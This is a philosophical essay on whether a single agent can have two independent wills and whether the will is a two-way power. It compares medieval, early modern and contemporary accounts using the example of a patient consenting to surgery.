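# Whether one agent can have two independent wills, and what a will is as a power

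## What does it mean to ask whether someone has two wills?

A will, as philosophers and theologians have often used the word, is the power to choose and to set oneself to act for reasons. Most people assume that each person has exactly one. It is less obvious why, or whether a single subject could have two such powers and act by each of them independently. A woman who needs an operation may dread it and want to avoid it badly, yet still walk into the hospital and sign the consent form. People in her position say that part of them did not want to go. Something about her is double, but it could be her desires, her acts of choice, the things she wills, or her power of choosing itself.

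Inner conflict of this kind is one reason the question arose. Another is a seventh-century dispute among Christians over whether Christ, whom they held to be both God and man, had a divine will and a human will or only one. In the twentieth century, surgeons treated severe epilepsy by cutting the nerve fibres that join the two halves of the brain, and some patients then seemed to act on conflicting intentions. Engineers also build machines that pursue several goals at once, and people have begun to ask how many wills these machines have, if any.

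### What there could be two of

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, gives a harsher version of the operation example in New Advent's *Christ's unity of will*, an English text of one question from his *Summa Theologiae*. A man shrinks from burning but may still choose it for his health (presumably Aquinas means cautery). In *The Will*, a 1788 essay that Jonathan Bennett has put into modern English, Thomas Reid (2004) gives the milder example of a man who takes a drink he finds nauseating because it will do him good.

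Desires are the easiest to count. The patient has at least two that conflict, one for health and one for staying out of the operating theatre. Reid denies that a desire is an act of will. He considers it only an incitement to will. We can desire almost anything, including bread, relief from pain and our children's good behaviour, but we can will only our own actions, and only those we believe are in our power. So the patient can desire that the surgery succeed, but she can't will it. She can will only actions such as signing, lying down or holding out her arm. The same distinction applies to Reid's thirsty man who decides not to drink, and to his judge who would like the criminal to live but condemns him. Each has a strong desire but determines to act against it, and only the determination is an exercise of will.

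Reid was arguing against a looser usage that counted all the passions and appetites as "will". On that usage, anyone who has ever felt tempted has two or more wills, and little follows from having them. Aquinas partly keeps this usage, counting the appetite of the senses as a will "by participation" because it can obey reason, but he holds that a human being has, properly speaking, one will, the will of reason.

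Suppose that the patient signs on Monday, cancels on Tuesday and books again on Wednesday. She has performed three acts of will, the second of which undid the first, but nobody would infer that she has three wills. Even if she never wavers, Aquinas finds two acts in her, willing health for its own sake and willing the treatment only for the sake of health. He says these acts differ in kind but belong to one power, because in both she is drawn to something as good. Reid would presumably count only one act of will, her determination to go through with the treatment. Health is not an action, so for him her attachment to it is a desire. Neither philosopher needs a second power to explain the case, though they disagree about the number of acts.

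The number of things someone wills does not show how many wills she has either. A patient who agrees to have two teeth out at one sitting has willed two things in one decision. The remaining sense of "will" is the power itself, which the woman had before anyone mentioned surgery and which, on the usual view, she still has under the anaesthetic, when she chooses nothing. Saying that she has two wills in this sense is a much stronger claim than saying that she feels torn. The case as described neither requires nor rules out two such powers, since we cannot infer how many powers someone has from how conflicted she feels.

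### The eye, the seeing and the thing seen

An old comparison with sight helps to keep these apart. New Advent's *On the Trinity (Book XI)*, a translation of Augustine's early fifth-century work, distinguishes the thing seen, such as a flame, from the seeing of it, which does not exist until someone looks, though the flame may have been there before. The sense of sight is a third thing. Augustine argues that if it were not already in us, we would be no different from the blind whenever we sat in the dark or closed our eyes.

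In the case of the will, the power of choosing corresponds to sight, the act of choosing to seeing, and what one chooses to the flame. John of Damascus, an eighth-century monk and theologian, also compares willing to seeing in CCEL's *Concerning the volitions and free-will of our Lord Jesus Christ*, a chapter from his handbook of Christian doctrine. He says that all human beings have the faculty of willing by nature, just as they have sight, but that how they will varies from person to person, as some people see well and others badly. This *mode of willing*, the particular way someone uses the power, is a further thing that might differ or change while the power stays the same.

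Augustine also noticed that when the two eyes do not converge properly, a single lamp flame looks like two, and that the extra flame disappears if one eye is shut. There is one flame, but there are two images of it and two eyes, and we cannot tell from these numbers how many powers of sight there are. tak.la's *Concerning Sensation*, another chapter by John of Damascus, distinguishes the faculty of sight from the organs through which it works, the eyes and the nerves of the brain. The eye therefore stands for the power only loosely. A person with two eyes does not obviously have two powers of sight, and the same caution applies to counting wills by counting halves of a brain.

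Much of the difficulty comes from using one word for all of this. Reid remarks that "will" serves in English both for the power and for the act, and he prefers "volition" for the act. Greek has a similar ambiguity. John of Damascus warns, in CCEL's *Concerning Passion and Energy*, that the noun *thelēma* sometimes means the faculty and sometimes the thing willed. A blog post on his terminology, *John Damascene's view on the will* (2023), objects that "will" in modern English is a word for something active, and suggests translating the Greek term for the power as "disposition". That objection seems too strong, since someone who says that a child has a will of her own does not mean that she is choosing something at that moment. Still, confusion is possible, and the simplest remedy is to keep "will" for the power, "volition" for a single act of willing, and "the thing willed" for its object.

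The medieval Franciscan John Duns Scotus distinguished "two wills" in another sense, one with an affection for advantage or happiness and the other with an affection for justice. He traced the idea to Anselm of Canterbury, though Schumacher, in *The Two-Wills Theory in the Franciscan Tradition*, argues that the two men understood it quite differently. The patient might have both affections if she dreads the operation for herself but goes through with it because her children depend on her. Saying that she has "two wills" could then mean either that she has two powers of choosing or that she has one power with two leanings.

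### Bearer, nature and person

Every power has a *bearer*, the single subject that has the power and acts by it. A magnet is the bearer of its power to attract iron, and the patient is the bearer of her will.

We can ask what any bearer is. The answer is its *nature*, the kind of thing it is together with the powers that belong to that kind. The patient is a human being, and human beings can see, digest and choose. We can also ask who some bearers are, though not who the magnet is. The answer is the *person*, the one to whom we ascribe the actions and whom we thank or blame for them. John of Damascus draws the same distinction between what has the faculty of will, such as man, and the one who uses it, such as Peter.

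Ordinarily, whether wills go with natures or with persons makes no difference to how many wills someone has. The patient in the hospital bed is one human being and one person, and we can assume she has one will, whether she has it because she is human or because she is who she is. But someone with two natures would have two wills if wills go with natures and only one if they go with persons, and the dispute about Christ depended on which of these is true.

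"One" and "two" are also ambiguous. John of Damascus writes that human beings, since they have one nature, have one natural will, though their acts of will differ. He presumably means that Peter and Paul have the same kind of power, not that they share a single power. In another chapter, excerpted in *Damascus Orthodox faith 308*, he gives the principle behind this, which is that we can count things only in so far as they differ, and even Peter and Paul are not two in every respect. "Two wills" may therefore mean wills of two kinds, such as a divine one and a human one, or two wills of the same kind, such as any two people have. An argument that one bearer has two wills in one of these senses need not show that it has two in the other.

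### Four grades of independence

Suppose that someone does have two wills in the sense of two powers. It is still unclear how far apart they are. "Independent" can mean at least four things:

1. The powers are distinct: there are two of them and not one under two descriptions.
2. The bearer can exercise each without exercising the other.
3. The bearer can will opposite things by them on the same matter.
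4. Neither determines the other: what the bearer wills by one does not settle what he wills by the other.

Sight and touch are an example of two powers in one bearer that pass every test, if "judge" replaces "will" in the last two tests. They are distinct. One can feel a table in the dark and see the moon without touching it. The two senses can also give opposite results on a single matter, as when an oar half under water looks bent but feels straight. The oar goes on looking bent even while one runs a hand along it. So the idea of one subject with two independent powers is not absurd. Two wills are harder to make sense of than two senses that disagree, because a will is supposed to settle what its bearer does, and the patient cannot both go into the operating theatre and stay out of it.

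A claim that someone has two wills can fail at any of the four points. If Aquinas and Reid are right, the claim that the patient has two wills already fails at the first. Her resolve is a volition, but the dread that opposes it is a desire, not a volition from a second power. Her case is easy to mistake for the third grade because her dread and her resolve are opposed on the same matter.

Two powers can pass the first test but fail the second. Suppose one member of a committee may only propose motions and another may only second them. Their powers are different, but the seconder can do nothing until somebody has proposed a motion. Similarly, if a person had a second will that could only endorse what he had already willed by the first, he would have two wills only at the first grade.

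Two officials might each have a power they can use alone, one over the budget and the other over the staff. They would pass the second test but fail the third, because there is no matter on which both can decide. The same would be true of a person who had one will for speaking and another for moving about, if that is possible.

The fourth test distinguishes opposing another will from being one's own master. Aquinas compares three instruments: an axe, which a craftsman simply pushes; a horse, which a rider moves through its appetite; and a servant, whom a master moves by a command that works through the servant's own will. The servant has a will in the full sense, and he may well be able to want the opposite of what his master wants. But if the command always settles what he finally wills, his will is not independent of his master's at the fourth grade. The council that ruled on the dispute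 about Christ in 681 confessed "two natural wills" and, in the same statement, described the human one as subject to the divine. This appears to assert two wills at the first grade and deny them independence at the fourth, so a critic who attacks the doctrine for making Christ a battleground is attacking a claim that is not part of it.

Two wills can meet a later grade of independence without meeting every earlier one. The budget official and the staff official fail the third test, but they may still pass the fourth by leaving each other's decisions entirely alone. Two choosers who never made a mistake about what was best might also always agree, without either influencing the other. So a long record of agreement between two wills is poor evidence that one governs the other, and it does not show that there is only one will. Independence in the strongest sense requires all four grades.

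### A different question from free will

One can ask how many wills someone has without asking whether any of them is free. Reid, in *On the Liberty of Moral Agents*, defines an agent's liberty as "a power over the determinations of his own will", which is more than having a will. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Reid* lists will and power over one's will as separate requirements for being an agent in Reid's sense. A being might have one will, or two, even if earlier causes fixed all its volitions.

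The ideas we now associate with the word "will" also came together slowly. Gifford Archives' *The Concept of Will*, a lecture chapter on ancient philosophy, traces freedom and responsibility, as well as will-power, to early Greek texts that kept will-power separate from the other two. In the *Republic*, Plato gives something like will-power to the spirited part of the soul and connects choice with responsibility in a different passage, but he never links the two ideas. The patient may need will-power to get through the hospital door, but having more or less of it would not change how many wills she has.

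The question of freedom does return at the fourth grade. If what someone wills by one of his wills settles what he wills by the other, it is fair to ask whether he is free in the second. Many would say he is not if the first will were another person's. But here both wills are his, and it is not obvious that a person loses any freedom when his own choice determines him.

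## What is a will if it is a power?

A magnet attracts iron whenever the iron is close enough and nothing is in the way. The woman who needs an operation seems different, because with the consent form in front of her and a pen in her hand, she can sign or not sign. Many philosophers who regard the will as a power have thought that this ability distinguishes it from powers like the magnet's. Recent writers call a power like hers a *two-way power*, one that its bearer can exercise or withhold in the same circumstances, and a power like the magnet's a *one-way power*. They disagree about what a two-way power would have to be like, and some doubt that one could exist.

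### Aristotle's doctor

In *Metaphysics*, Aristotle contrasts heat with medicine. Something hot can only heat, but a doctor can use medicine to produce either health or disease, because medicine is a kind of knowledge. Anyone who knows what health is also knows what its absence is. Aristotle grants that medicine is about health in its own right and about disease only indirectly. Even so, curing and poisoning start from the same source in the doctor, who needs no second skill to poison. Aristotle calls powers of this kind rational.

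Fire heats wax whenever the two meet and nothing interferes. A rational power such as medicine cannot work this way, because it can produce either health or disease, and a doctor who approached a patient would produce both at once, which is impossible. Aristotle concludes that something else must determine which one the doctor produces, and he calls it "desire or will". A person does whichever of the two things she desires decisively. He adds that someone may have a wish or an appetite to do contrary things at the same time, but she will not do both, because she never had a power to do both together. This roughly fits the woman who dreads her operation, and Aristotle does not posit a second power to explain her conflict.

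In this argument, the doctor's knowledge is open to opposites, and the will is whatever settles how he uses it. We cannot simply say that the will is open to opposites in the same way, because something further would then have to settle how he wills, and so on without end. In *Free Will and Mental Powers* (*Topoi*, 2018), van Miltenburg and Ometto conclude that choice cannot solve Aristotle's problem if it is itself two-way in the sense that medicine is. Much of the later debate is about how to stop this regress.

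Aristotle may not have believed in a two-way power of choosing. Campbell (2026), in *Rational Powers and Knowledge of Counterparts in Aristotle*, argues that Aristotle recognises no single power to act or not to act. On Campbell's reading, a doctor exercises the power of medicine by contemplating health or disease, and brings about either one only with the help of desire or choice, which is itself only part of the cause. So even medicine is not a power to produce two opposite changes. Defenders of two-way powers cite Aristotle's remark in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that where acting is up to us, not acting is up to us too. Campbell takes this to mean only that we, and not nature, necessity or chance, are the cause of what we leave undone. His case is strong, since Aristotle's official discussion of causal powers lists only rational and non-rational ones. But a two-way power could still exist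 even if Aristotle did not recognise it.

Gifford Archives describes two notions in Aristotle that are close to that of a will. *Boulēsis* is a rational desire for something good, such as health, and *proairesis* is a desire for the means one has worked out to get it, such as a diet of dry food. Neither is a general faculty for making decisions. The editors' *Introduction* (2026) to a journal issue on two-way powers follows the historian Michael Frede in tracing the idea of such a faculty to the Stoics of late antiquity, from whom Christian writers such as Augustine adopted it.

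### Aquinas on wanting what one understands to be good

For Aquinas the will is an appetite, like hunger, but it responds to what we understand to be good rather than to what we sense. In *Of The Manner In Which The Will Is Moved*, an English text of one question from the *Summa*, he writes that the will tends naturally to "good in general", as every power tends to its own object. It also tends to whatever suits the person's other powers and the person as a whole. With a single will, the patient can therefore want both to keep her hearing and to stay alive, though surgery may force her to give up one for the other.

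If the will has a natural direction, it seems to want some things of necessity, but Aquinas argues that it can do so and still be a will. New Advent's *Question 82. The will* opens with the objection, taken from Augustine, that what is necessary is not voluntary. Aquinas replies by distinguishing kinds of necessity. In *Part 1, Question 82*, another translation of the same text, he says that nobody can be forced to will something, because force goes against the will's own inclination, which a voluntary act must follow. But a traveller who wills to cross the sea must will to take a ship if there is no other way over, and this necessity is compatible with willing. So is the natural necessity by which the will holds to its ultimate end, as the intellect holds to first principles.

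The will that Aquinas describes is therefore two-way about only some things. The patient can't help wanting to be happy, but she can choose among the things that might make her so. How much room this leaves her depends on whether her choice must follow her judgement about which course is best. The *Introduction* illustrates the medieval dispute with the apostle Peter, who deliberates about whether to deny Christ and concludes, out of fear, that he had better do so. Intellectualists held that his choice had to follow this judgement, and voluntarists held that it did not have to. On one reading, Aquinas was an intellectualist.

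Intellectualism stops the regress, because the final judgement settles the choice. But it also makes the will look rather like heat, because given that judgement and no obstacle, the will produces one result. Peter could have chosen differently only if he had judged differently.

### Scotus and Reid on a power that need not act

Scotus did not accept this consequence. He kept Aristotle's division of powers but, as Burke (2005) explains in *The Possibility of Free Will*, based it on how a power comes to act. He calls a power nature if it "cannot fail to act when not impeded from without", and will if it can produce either of two opposite acts, or neither. On this view Peter could have judged that denying Christ was best and still have chosen not to deny him, or made no choice at all.

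When we ask what decides, Scotus answers that nothing stands between the will and its act. He says there is no further reason why the will is a cause of this kind, and anyone who insists on one will have to look for reasons forever. Burke reports that Scotus considers two objections, one of which is that basic truths are necessary, whereas it is contingent that the will wills. Scotus replies that a contingent truth can't follow from necessary ones, so a chain of contingent truths has to end in one that doesn't follow from any other. His logic is sound, but it shows only that some contingent truth is basic, and that truth might concern something other than the will.

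The other objection is that we should not believe in such a power if we can't prove it from the nature of the will. Scotus appeals to experience instead. Someone who wills a thing experiences that he could have willed against it ("nilled" it) or not willed it. Advice, rewards and punishments would also be pointless if nobody could do otherwise. Scotus also borrows the philosopher Avicenna's suggestion that we should beat and burn those who deny contingency until they confess that it is possible for them not to be tormented. That argument seems to prove too little, because a victim may agree that his torment could have failed to happen, but the same is true of an event that happens by pure chance. The appeal to experience is better, though a sceptic could answer that the patient fails to notice what moved her to sign.

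Scotus and his followers also have trouble explaining the role of reasons. The sixteenth-century philosopher Francisco Suárez agreed with Scotus that the will need not obey the intellect's final judgement. Dominik Perler, whose paper the *Introduction* summarises, does not think it irrational to reject a course of action that is less than completely good. But Suárez also allows the will to choose a lesser good over a greater one, and Perler thinks Suárez never properly explains how this is possible.

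For Reid, a being has active power only if it can either exert that power or refrain from exerting it. A fire therefore has no active power in his sense, because it cannot refrain from burning.

### One power or two?

The idea of two-way powers fell out of fashion for much of the twentieth century, but E. J. Lowe, Maria Alvarez and Helen Steward, among others, revived it in the 2000s. Lowe says the will is a two-way power, while Alvarez and Steward say agency in general is one. According to the *Introduction*, Alvarez has explored ways of reconciling such powers with determinism, and Steward and Lowe think the two are incompatible.

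Steward (2020), in *Agency as a Two-Way Power*, describes agency as a power to settle how things go. When the patient signs, she settles something that her whole past, including her own thoughts and feelings, had left open. Water, by contrast, must dissolve copper sulphate in the right conditions. Steward does not require the agent to deliberate or even to decide consciously, and she thinks many animals have two-way powers.

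Kim Frost has raised a dilemma for all such views. He starts from the common assumption that a power is defined at least in part by what it is a power to do. If one description covers both signing and refraining, for example "acting", with refraining as a special kind of action, then the patient's supposed power to sign or refrain is an ordinary power to do one kind of thing. Similarly, being able to cry on any day of the week does not make crying a seven-way power. If no single description covers both, she has one power to sign and another to refrain. In neither case does she have a special sort of power.

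Aristotle's appeal to desire invites a related objection. Suppose wanting most to sign is one more condition, like the right temperature for a chemical reaction, and once it is present she must sign. Her power to sign is then a one-way power triggered by a desire. Philosophers who think free action is compatible with determinism can accept this, but it means that she could not have done otherwise in exactly the same conditions.

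In reply to Frost, Steward denies that a two-way power needs two kinds of exercise. Someone exercises the power to sing only by singing, and keeping quiet does not normally exercise it. The power is two-way because a singer who has the chance to sing may sing or not sing. On this view the number two is not arbitrary, since not singing is the negation of singing. Steward also suggests that desire need not be a separate condition that triggers the power. If the patient signed voluntarily, that is enough for us to say, in one sense of "want", that she wanted to sign more than to do anything else open to her. Steward admits that Aristotle probably did not think of desire in this way.

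I think this is a good answer to the charge that the idea is incoherent, though it does not show that anyone has such a power.

It is harder to distinguish the patient's power from mere chance. Van Miltenburg and Ometto object that a radium atom may also decay or not decay at a given moment, and nothing beforehand settles which. Steward once accepted that radium has a two-way power, but she now thinks this was a mistake. She says radium has a general power to emit particles but lacks the power, at noon, to emit one at noon, because nothing could get it to emit one then. Water does have the power at noon to dissolve salt at noon, as we would see if we added some. But on Steward's view, no prior conditions guarantee that the patient signs at noon either. If the lack of a trigger deprives radium of the power, we need to know why it does not deprive the patient of hers. The natural answer is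 that signing is up to her and decay is not up to the atom, but the two-way power was meant to explain that difference.

Lowe says that an atom can fail to decay but can't refrain from decaying. He takes the will to be a power whose exercises are volitions, and the patient can have a volition to sign or a volition not to sign. Van Miltenburg and Ometto point out that people often leave something undone without having decided against it. For example, someone might think of phoning a friend on her birthday and then water the plants instead, without ever deciding not to call.

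Van Miltenburg and Ometto's more serious complaint is that a volition comes too late to direct the will. If it results from exercising the will, it can't also direct the will one way or the other, so we seem to need a further power to do that. Lowe answers that the agent does not cause her volition but just has it, and that having it is her willing. They reply that the volition still results from exercising the will. But a regress of powers starts only if something has to direct the will before it acts, and Lowe could deny this, as Scotus did. Lowe would still have to explain why people's choices typically match what they take to be the better reasons. Derk Pereboom calls such a match an "unexplained coincidence" in Timothy O'Connor's similar theory.

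Frost's own solution to the dilemma returns to Aristotle's doctor. Medicine is properly a power to heal, but the poisoner exercises it too, because someone who knows the steps towards health also knows the steps away from it. Frost has since argued that Aristotle's view is the only one on which neither of the opposite exercises is accidental to the power, and that this view has little to do with freedom. Steward doubts that the account extends to other kinds of knowledge, since it is hard to see what, in knowing French, would correspond to the opposite of health. Even if she is wrong, Frost has explained only the unity of a skill, and the doctor's skill does not settle his choice between curing and poisoning.

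### A power with no typical result

Van Miltenburg and Ometto argue instead that the power to act, unlike most powers, is not directed at a particular type of result. Salt exercises its solubility when it dissolves, whether quickly or slowly, but not when it melts. A person may exercise the power to act by raising an arm, baking a cake or signing a form, and merely having the power does not incline her towards any of these. Its exercises have in common only that they are all intentional actions.

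According to Van Miltenburg and Ometto, such a power produces one particular action because the patient directs it as she exercises it, by making up her mind. If circumstances directed it instead, it would be like the solubility of salt, which dissolves faster or slower depending on the temperature.

They compare this to inference, drawing on the philosopher Matthew Boyle. Suppose she believes that her surgeon is never late and then learns that the operation is at nine. Seeing that these are reasons to believe he will be there at nine is already believing it. Likewise, in practical reasoning, seeing why she should sign and making up her mind to do it are not two separate events, one triggering the other. They say that the power is rational in itself, and that reasons are not just the circumstances in which she happens to use it. They quote Kant, who held that the will "is nothing but practical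 reason".

This view explains better than Scotus's or Lowe's why choices tend to follow reasons, and it also offers an answer to Frost. The single description "intentional action" covers every exercise of the power, but that doesn't make the power one-way, because it doesn't aim at any particular kind of action. I think the comparison with inference is weakest where people act against their own judgement. The patient can see every reason for signing, accept them all and still put down the pen. If seeing the reasons and making up her mind were one event, it is unclear what she would be failing to do.

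Van Miltenburg and Ometto also consider the suggestion that people have many separate powers, one for playing the piano, another for baking and so on. They reply that we would still have to say what makes all of these powers of rational action, and that the answer is a generality that none of them has on its own. This matters for counting wills, because if a person could have a separate will for each thing she can do, it would be trivial that she has more than one.

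### It is the patient who wills

In the chapter on power in his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, John Locke defined the will as the mind's power to consider an idea or not to consider it, and to prefer moving a part of the body to keeping it at rest, or the reverse. The *Introduction* quotes this definition but credits it to Reid. Locke also warned that powers belong to agents and are not agents themselves. Just as a patient, rather than her sense of sight, sees a clock, it is the patient who consents to an operation, not her will.

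Philosophers often write as if the power acted, rather than the agent who has it. Scotus says that the will wills, and van Miltenburg and Ometto write that the power to act gives itself a direction, though they add in brackets that the agent gives it one by exercising it. The bracketed wording is safer and loses no meaning. Scotus's claim that the will determines itself can mean that the patient determines what she wills and that nothing prior settles it for her.

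The warning matters because talking about wills as agents can settle the number of agents in advance. If someone says that one of the patient's wills agreed to the surgery and the other refused, he has in effect described two people. He can no longer ask whether one bearer can have two wills, because he has made each will a bearer itself. To keep that question open, we have to be able to say that the patient would be the one who wills by both.

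The accounts also differ on what would count as a second will. If a will is a power for opposites, we should expect a single will to produce opposite volitions, such as the patient's signing and later cancelling. If Frost is right that a supposed two-way power may be just two one-way powers, then everyone who can either sign or refrain already has two powers, but counting each as a will would make having two wills ordinary. For Aquinas, a second will would presumably have to follow a second understanding of what is good, which is a much more demanding condition. And if Aristotle is right that a will's function is to decide between opposites, we should ask what decides when an agent has two wills.

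### What a thing needs in order to have a will

On Aristotle's account, a dog that could bite the postman but doesn't is acting voluntarily, as small children do, and may well have conflicting desires. But as Gifford Archives notes, he denies that animals have deliberate choice, which requires reasoning about means. Aquinas would say that the dog has only the appetite of the senses and not a will, because having a will requires understanding things as good. He calls animal behaviour voluntary only in a secondary sense.

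Scotus requires less understanding and more independence. Even with everything needed for acting in place, the dog would have to be able to will the bite, will against it or do neither, and no judgement or inclination could settle which. His best evidence for such a power is the experience of willing, which a dog can't report. Reid would require that the dog be able to exert its power or not, and that it believe the action is in its power. Lowe would ask whether the dog refrained from biting or merely failed to bite.

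Van Miltenburg and Ometto set a stricter condition, that the dog make up its mind for a reason and know why it is acting. Steward's condition is the easiest to meet, because the dog need only be able to bite or not bite given exactly the same past. But she is describing agency, which is broader than a will because it need not involve choosing or acting for reasons. A dog could therefore have a two-way power without a will.

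## What follows for counting wills if there is no such power?

Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), can say that a dog has a will because he takes the will to be "the act, not the faculty, of willing", rather than a power. He begins with small motions inside the body that come before visible movements such as walking and speaking. A motion towards something is an appetite, and a motion away from something is an aversion. An animal deliberates when it has appetites and aversions for the same thing by turns, mixed with hopes and fears, until it does the thing or thinks it impossible. The will is the last appetite or aversion, the one that leads straight to acting or holding back. On this account, a dog that hesitates in front of the postman and then bites him has willed to bite him.

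Several later philosophers also try to describe voluntary action without a distinct power of choosing. If any of them is right, the woman who needs an operation has no such power, let alone two. She might still have two wills in some other sense, which differs from one view to the next.

### One will for each deliberation

The medieval universities taught that the will is a rational appetite, which is roughly Aquinas's view. Hobbes objects that nobody could then act voluntarily against reason. He also denies that every appetite is a will. We may say that a man once had a will to do something he didn't do, but Hobbes calls this only an inclination. If the patient's passing appetites made her signing voluntary, her passing aversions would make it involuntary, and the same action would be both voluntary and involuntary. So her dread is not a second will. It would have been her will if it had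 come last and she had walked out. Harry Frankfurt's later notion of an effective desire, the one that moves a person to act, is similar.

When the patient signs on Monday, cancels on Tuesday and books again on Wednesday, Hobbes counts three wills rather than three acts of one will, but only because he calls each act a will.

If a will is the last appetite in a deliberation, as Hobbes defines it, then a patient deciding whether to sign a consent form can have two wills at once only if two of her deliberations end together. She might be deciding on the operation while wondering whether to let her sister stay in the room, and then nod to her sister as she signs. These two wills don't conflict, because they concern different things. Two opposed wills about signing are harder to find, since only one appetite can come last in a single deliberation. If her right hand signed while her left pushed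 the form away, there would be two actions, and perhaps a last appetite behind each. Whether she had deliberated twice, or once and badly, would depend on whether the appetites behind one hand ever competed with those behind the other. Hobbes's definition gives no way to distinguish two parallel deliberations from one confused one.

The definition also deals badly with decisions made in advance. If the patient makes up her mind on Monday to sign on Friday, Hobbes has to say that she is still deliberating until Friday, because she has neither signed nor come to think signing impossible. Yet people often make such decisions so that they can stop deliberating.

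### A feeling of starting something

In *Of liberty and necessity*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume also identifies the will with something that happens in us, but for him it is a feeling. When the patient reaches for the pen, she feels something she would not feel if a nurse lifted her hand. Hume says the will is "nothing but the internal impression we feel and are conscious of" when we knowingly begin a movement of the body or a new perception of the mind. He thinks it impossible to define this impression and pointless to describe it further.

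Taken literally, the definition leaves open whether the feeling helps produce the movement or only accompanies it. Later in the section, though, Hume treats motives, volitions and actions as a chain of causes like any other. He says that a prisoner on his way to the scaffold foresees his death as surely from the loyalty of his guards as from the working of the axe. In both cases, we observe only that one kind of event regularly follows another, never a deeper connection between them. So if a power of choosing lay behind the patient's volitions, neither she nor anyone else could observe it, and the same would be true of a second one.

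Hume claimed that he had left the received account of the will unchanged and revised only the account of matter. *The Will as Impression*, an article on his theory, rejects this claim as plainly false. That seems right, at least if the received account includes Aquinas and Scotus. They thought a person keeps her will even while she is choosing nothing, and nobody keeps an impression in that way.

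On this view, two wills would be two impressions. Hume gives us no way to decide whether a pianist who brings in both hands together has one impression or two. The patient could also have opposed impressions, if she knowingly starts to sign with one hand and knowingly starts to push the form away with the other. But if she is conscious of both, she has two wills only in the sense that someone with a headache and a sore foot has two pains. The case would be more interesting if nobody were conscious of both impressions together, because we would then have to ask whether they belonged to one subject at all.

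### The regress of volitions

Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) contains the best-known attack on volitions. Ryle rejects the theory that a bodily action is voluntary because a hidden mental act of willing caused it. He objects partly that people can't count their volitions. Nobody reports having performed five easy volitions and two difficult ones before lunch, and even believers in volitions can't say how many it takes to recite "Little Miss Muffet" backwards. He also asks whether someone can perform two or seven of them at once. These examples prove less than they seem to, because people certainly have thoughts but can't say how many they had before lunch.

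The more serious objection is a regress. Ryle's example is pulling a trigger, but it works equally well for signing a form:

1. An act is voluntary only if it results from a volition.
2. This applies to mental acts as well as bodily movements, since we also praise people for concentrating on their algebra and blame them for what they imagine.
3. A volition is a mental act, so it is either voluntary or involuntary.
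4. If the patient's volition to sign is involuntary, she can't help willing to sign, and it is absurd to call her signing voluntary.
5. If her volition is voluntary, it must result from an earlier volition, which must result from a still earlier one, and so on without end.
6. So volitions cannot be what makes her signing voluntary.

Ryle considers the reply that "voluntary" and "involuntary" do not apply to volitions at all, which would reject the third step. He answers that "virtuous" and "wicked" presumably would not apply to them either, which might embarrass moralists who base everything on volitions. That embarrassment would not restart the regress, and Hobbes can accept the reply without it. Pomona College's course notes, *History of Modern Philosophy* (2025), explain that willing is not an action on his definition, so there cannot be a will to will. Hobbes can also reject the fourth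 step, because he holds that an action is voluntary if it proceeds from the will, whether or not the agent could help having that will.

Someone who believes in a power of choosing is more likely to reject the first step. They would say that the patient's volition is the exercise of her will and is itself something she does, so it needs no earlier volition to make it voluntary. Ryle could ask why signing can't also be voluntary in its own right. The answer must be that a movement, unlike a volition, needs something else to make it voluntary. A hand can move because of a spasm or because someone else is guiding it, so something has to distinguish these movements from signing. But a volition that somebody else performed would not be the patient's. This seems enough to stop the regress, though it doesn't explain why she had that volition and not another, which was also a difficulty for Lowe.

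Weir (1985), in *Sitting on Ryle's dilemma*, describes the theory in a way that suits this reply. He writes that its proponents use volitions to explain the difference between voluntary and involuntary movements, and base the distinction between actions and mere events on that. If the theory is only about movements, it does not imply that every volition needs another. Its defenders would still have to explain what makes concentrating on algebra voluntary.

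The regress also assumes that a volition is a separate event before the action, so it does not count against a two-way power like Steward's, which the patient exercises simply by signing. Ryle himself relies on more modest powers. To find out whether a boy is at fault for tying a granny knot instead of a reef knot, we ask whether he had learned to tie a reef knot and whether panic, numb fingers or another person prevented him. We do not ask what he willed beforehand. Strength of will is likewise a propensity to stick to a task despite boredom, fatigue or fear.

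If "two wills" means anything on this view, it might mean two propensities of this kind. The patient could be tenacious about saving for a house and equally tenacious about gambling, so that each project ruins the other. Calling her strong-willed in both respects would only describe how one woman behaves.

### Intentions as causes

Ryle thought it a mistake to look to causes for what makes a movement voluntary. Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, which collects papers published from 1963 onwards, argues that we cannot understand acting for a reason without the idea of a cause. The patient wants to live and believes that signing will help, but she signs for that reason only if this desire and belief cause her to sign. Other philosophers had objected that causes involve general laws, but we usually know why someone acted without knowing any such laws. Davidson accepts that explanations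 by reasons don't depend on laws the way scientific explanations do, but he thinks they can still be causal.

A theory of this kind can avoid the regress because intending is a state and not a further act, so the patient does not have to intend to intend. Deciding may well be an act, and Ryle raises a similar regress for choices, but a causal theorist can say that her reasons caused her decision without any earlier decision.

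The causal theory also offers an explanation of why the patient accepts every reason for signing and still puts down the pen. Davidson argues that the reason with the strongest effect on someone need not be the one she considers best. The patient's dread can therefore override her judgement without her having a second will.

Davidson does not conclude that intentions and their effects can explain everything that philosophers once used the will to explain. He admits that his paper on agency does not provide the requested analysis of agency, and he came to think that freedom to act is a causal power that we can't define without mentioning intention. Part of the difficulty is that reasons can cause the right movement in the wrong way. The patient's wish to sign might make her so nervous that her hand jerks and happens to leave her signature on the form. Her reasons have caused the movement,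 but she has not signed intentionally.

The number of wills the theory allows depends on what intentions are. Davidson at first held that the phrase "the intention with which" someone acts does not refer to any thing or state. If so, the patient acts for reasons and there is nothing further to count. Davidson later treated intending to do something as the basic notion, which partly undermined his earlier view. If intentions are states, the patient has a great many of them, and it would make little sense to call each one a will.

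A more plausible candidate is a system of intentions, meaning a set of intentions that a person adjusts to fit one another. Suppose the patient has booked her operation for nine on Tuesday and has also promised to meet her son's train then. If she has merely forgotten, she will change one of the plans once she notices the clash. But suppose each plan keeps guiding what she packs and whom she phones, and noticing the clash never leads her to change either. She would then begin to look like someone with two systems of intentions. The systems could be opposed on the same matter, and neither would have to determine the other's contents, so they might be independent at all four grades. However, such separation comes in degrees, and in some cases there may be no exact number of systems.

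### Centres of decision

The views imply different numbers of wills even in an ordinary week. Suppose the patient has her operation on Thursday after signing, cancelling and booking again.

| View | Wills from Monday to Wednesday | Wills under the anaesthetic | What two at once would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| The will is a power | One | One | A second power of choosing |
| Hobbes | Three | None | Two deliberations |
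| Hume | At least three | None | Two impressions |
| Ryle | None, though she may be strong-willed | None, though she may still be strong-willed | At most, two propensities to stick to tasks |
| Causal theory | One system of intentions, or nothing to count | The same | Two systems of intentions |

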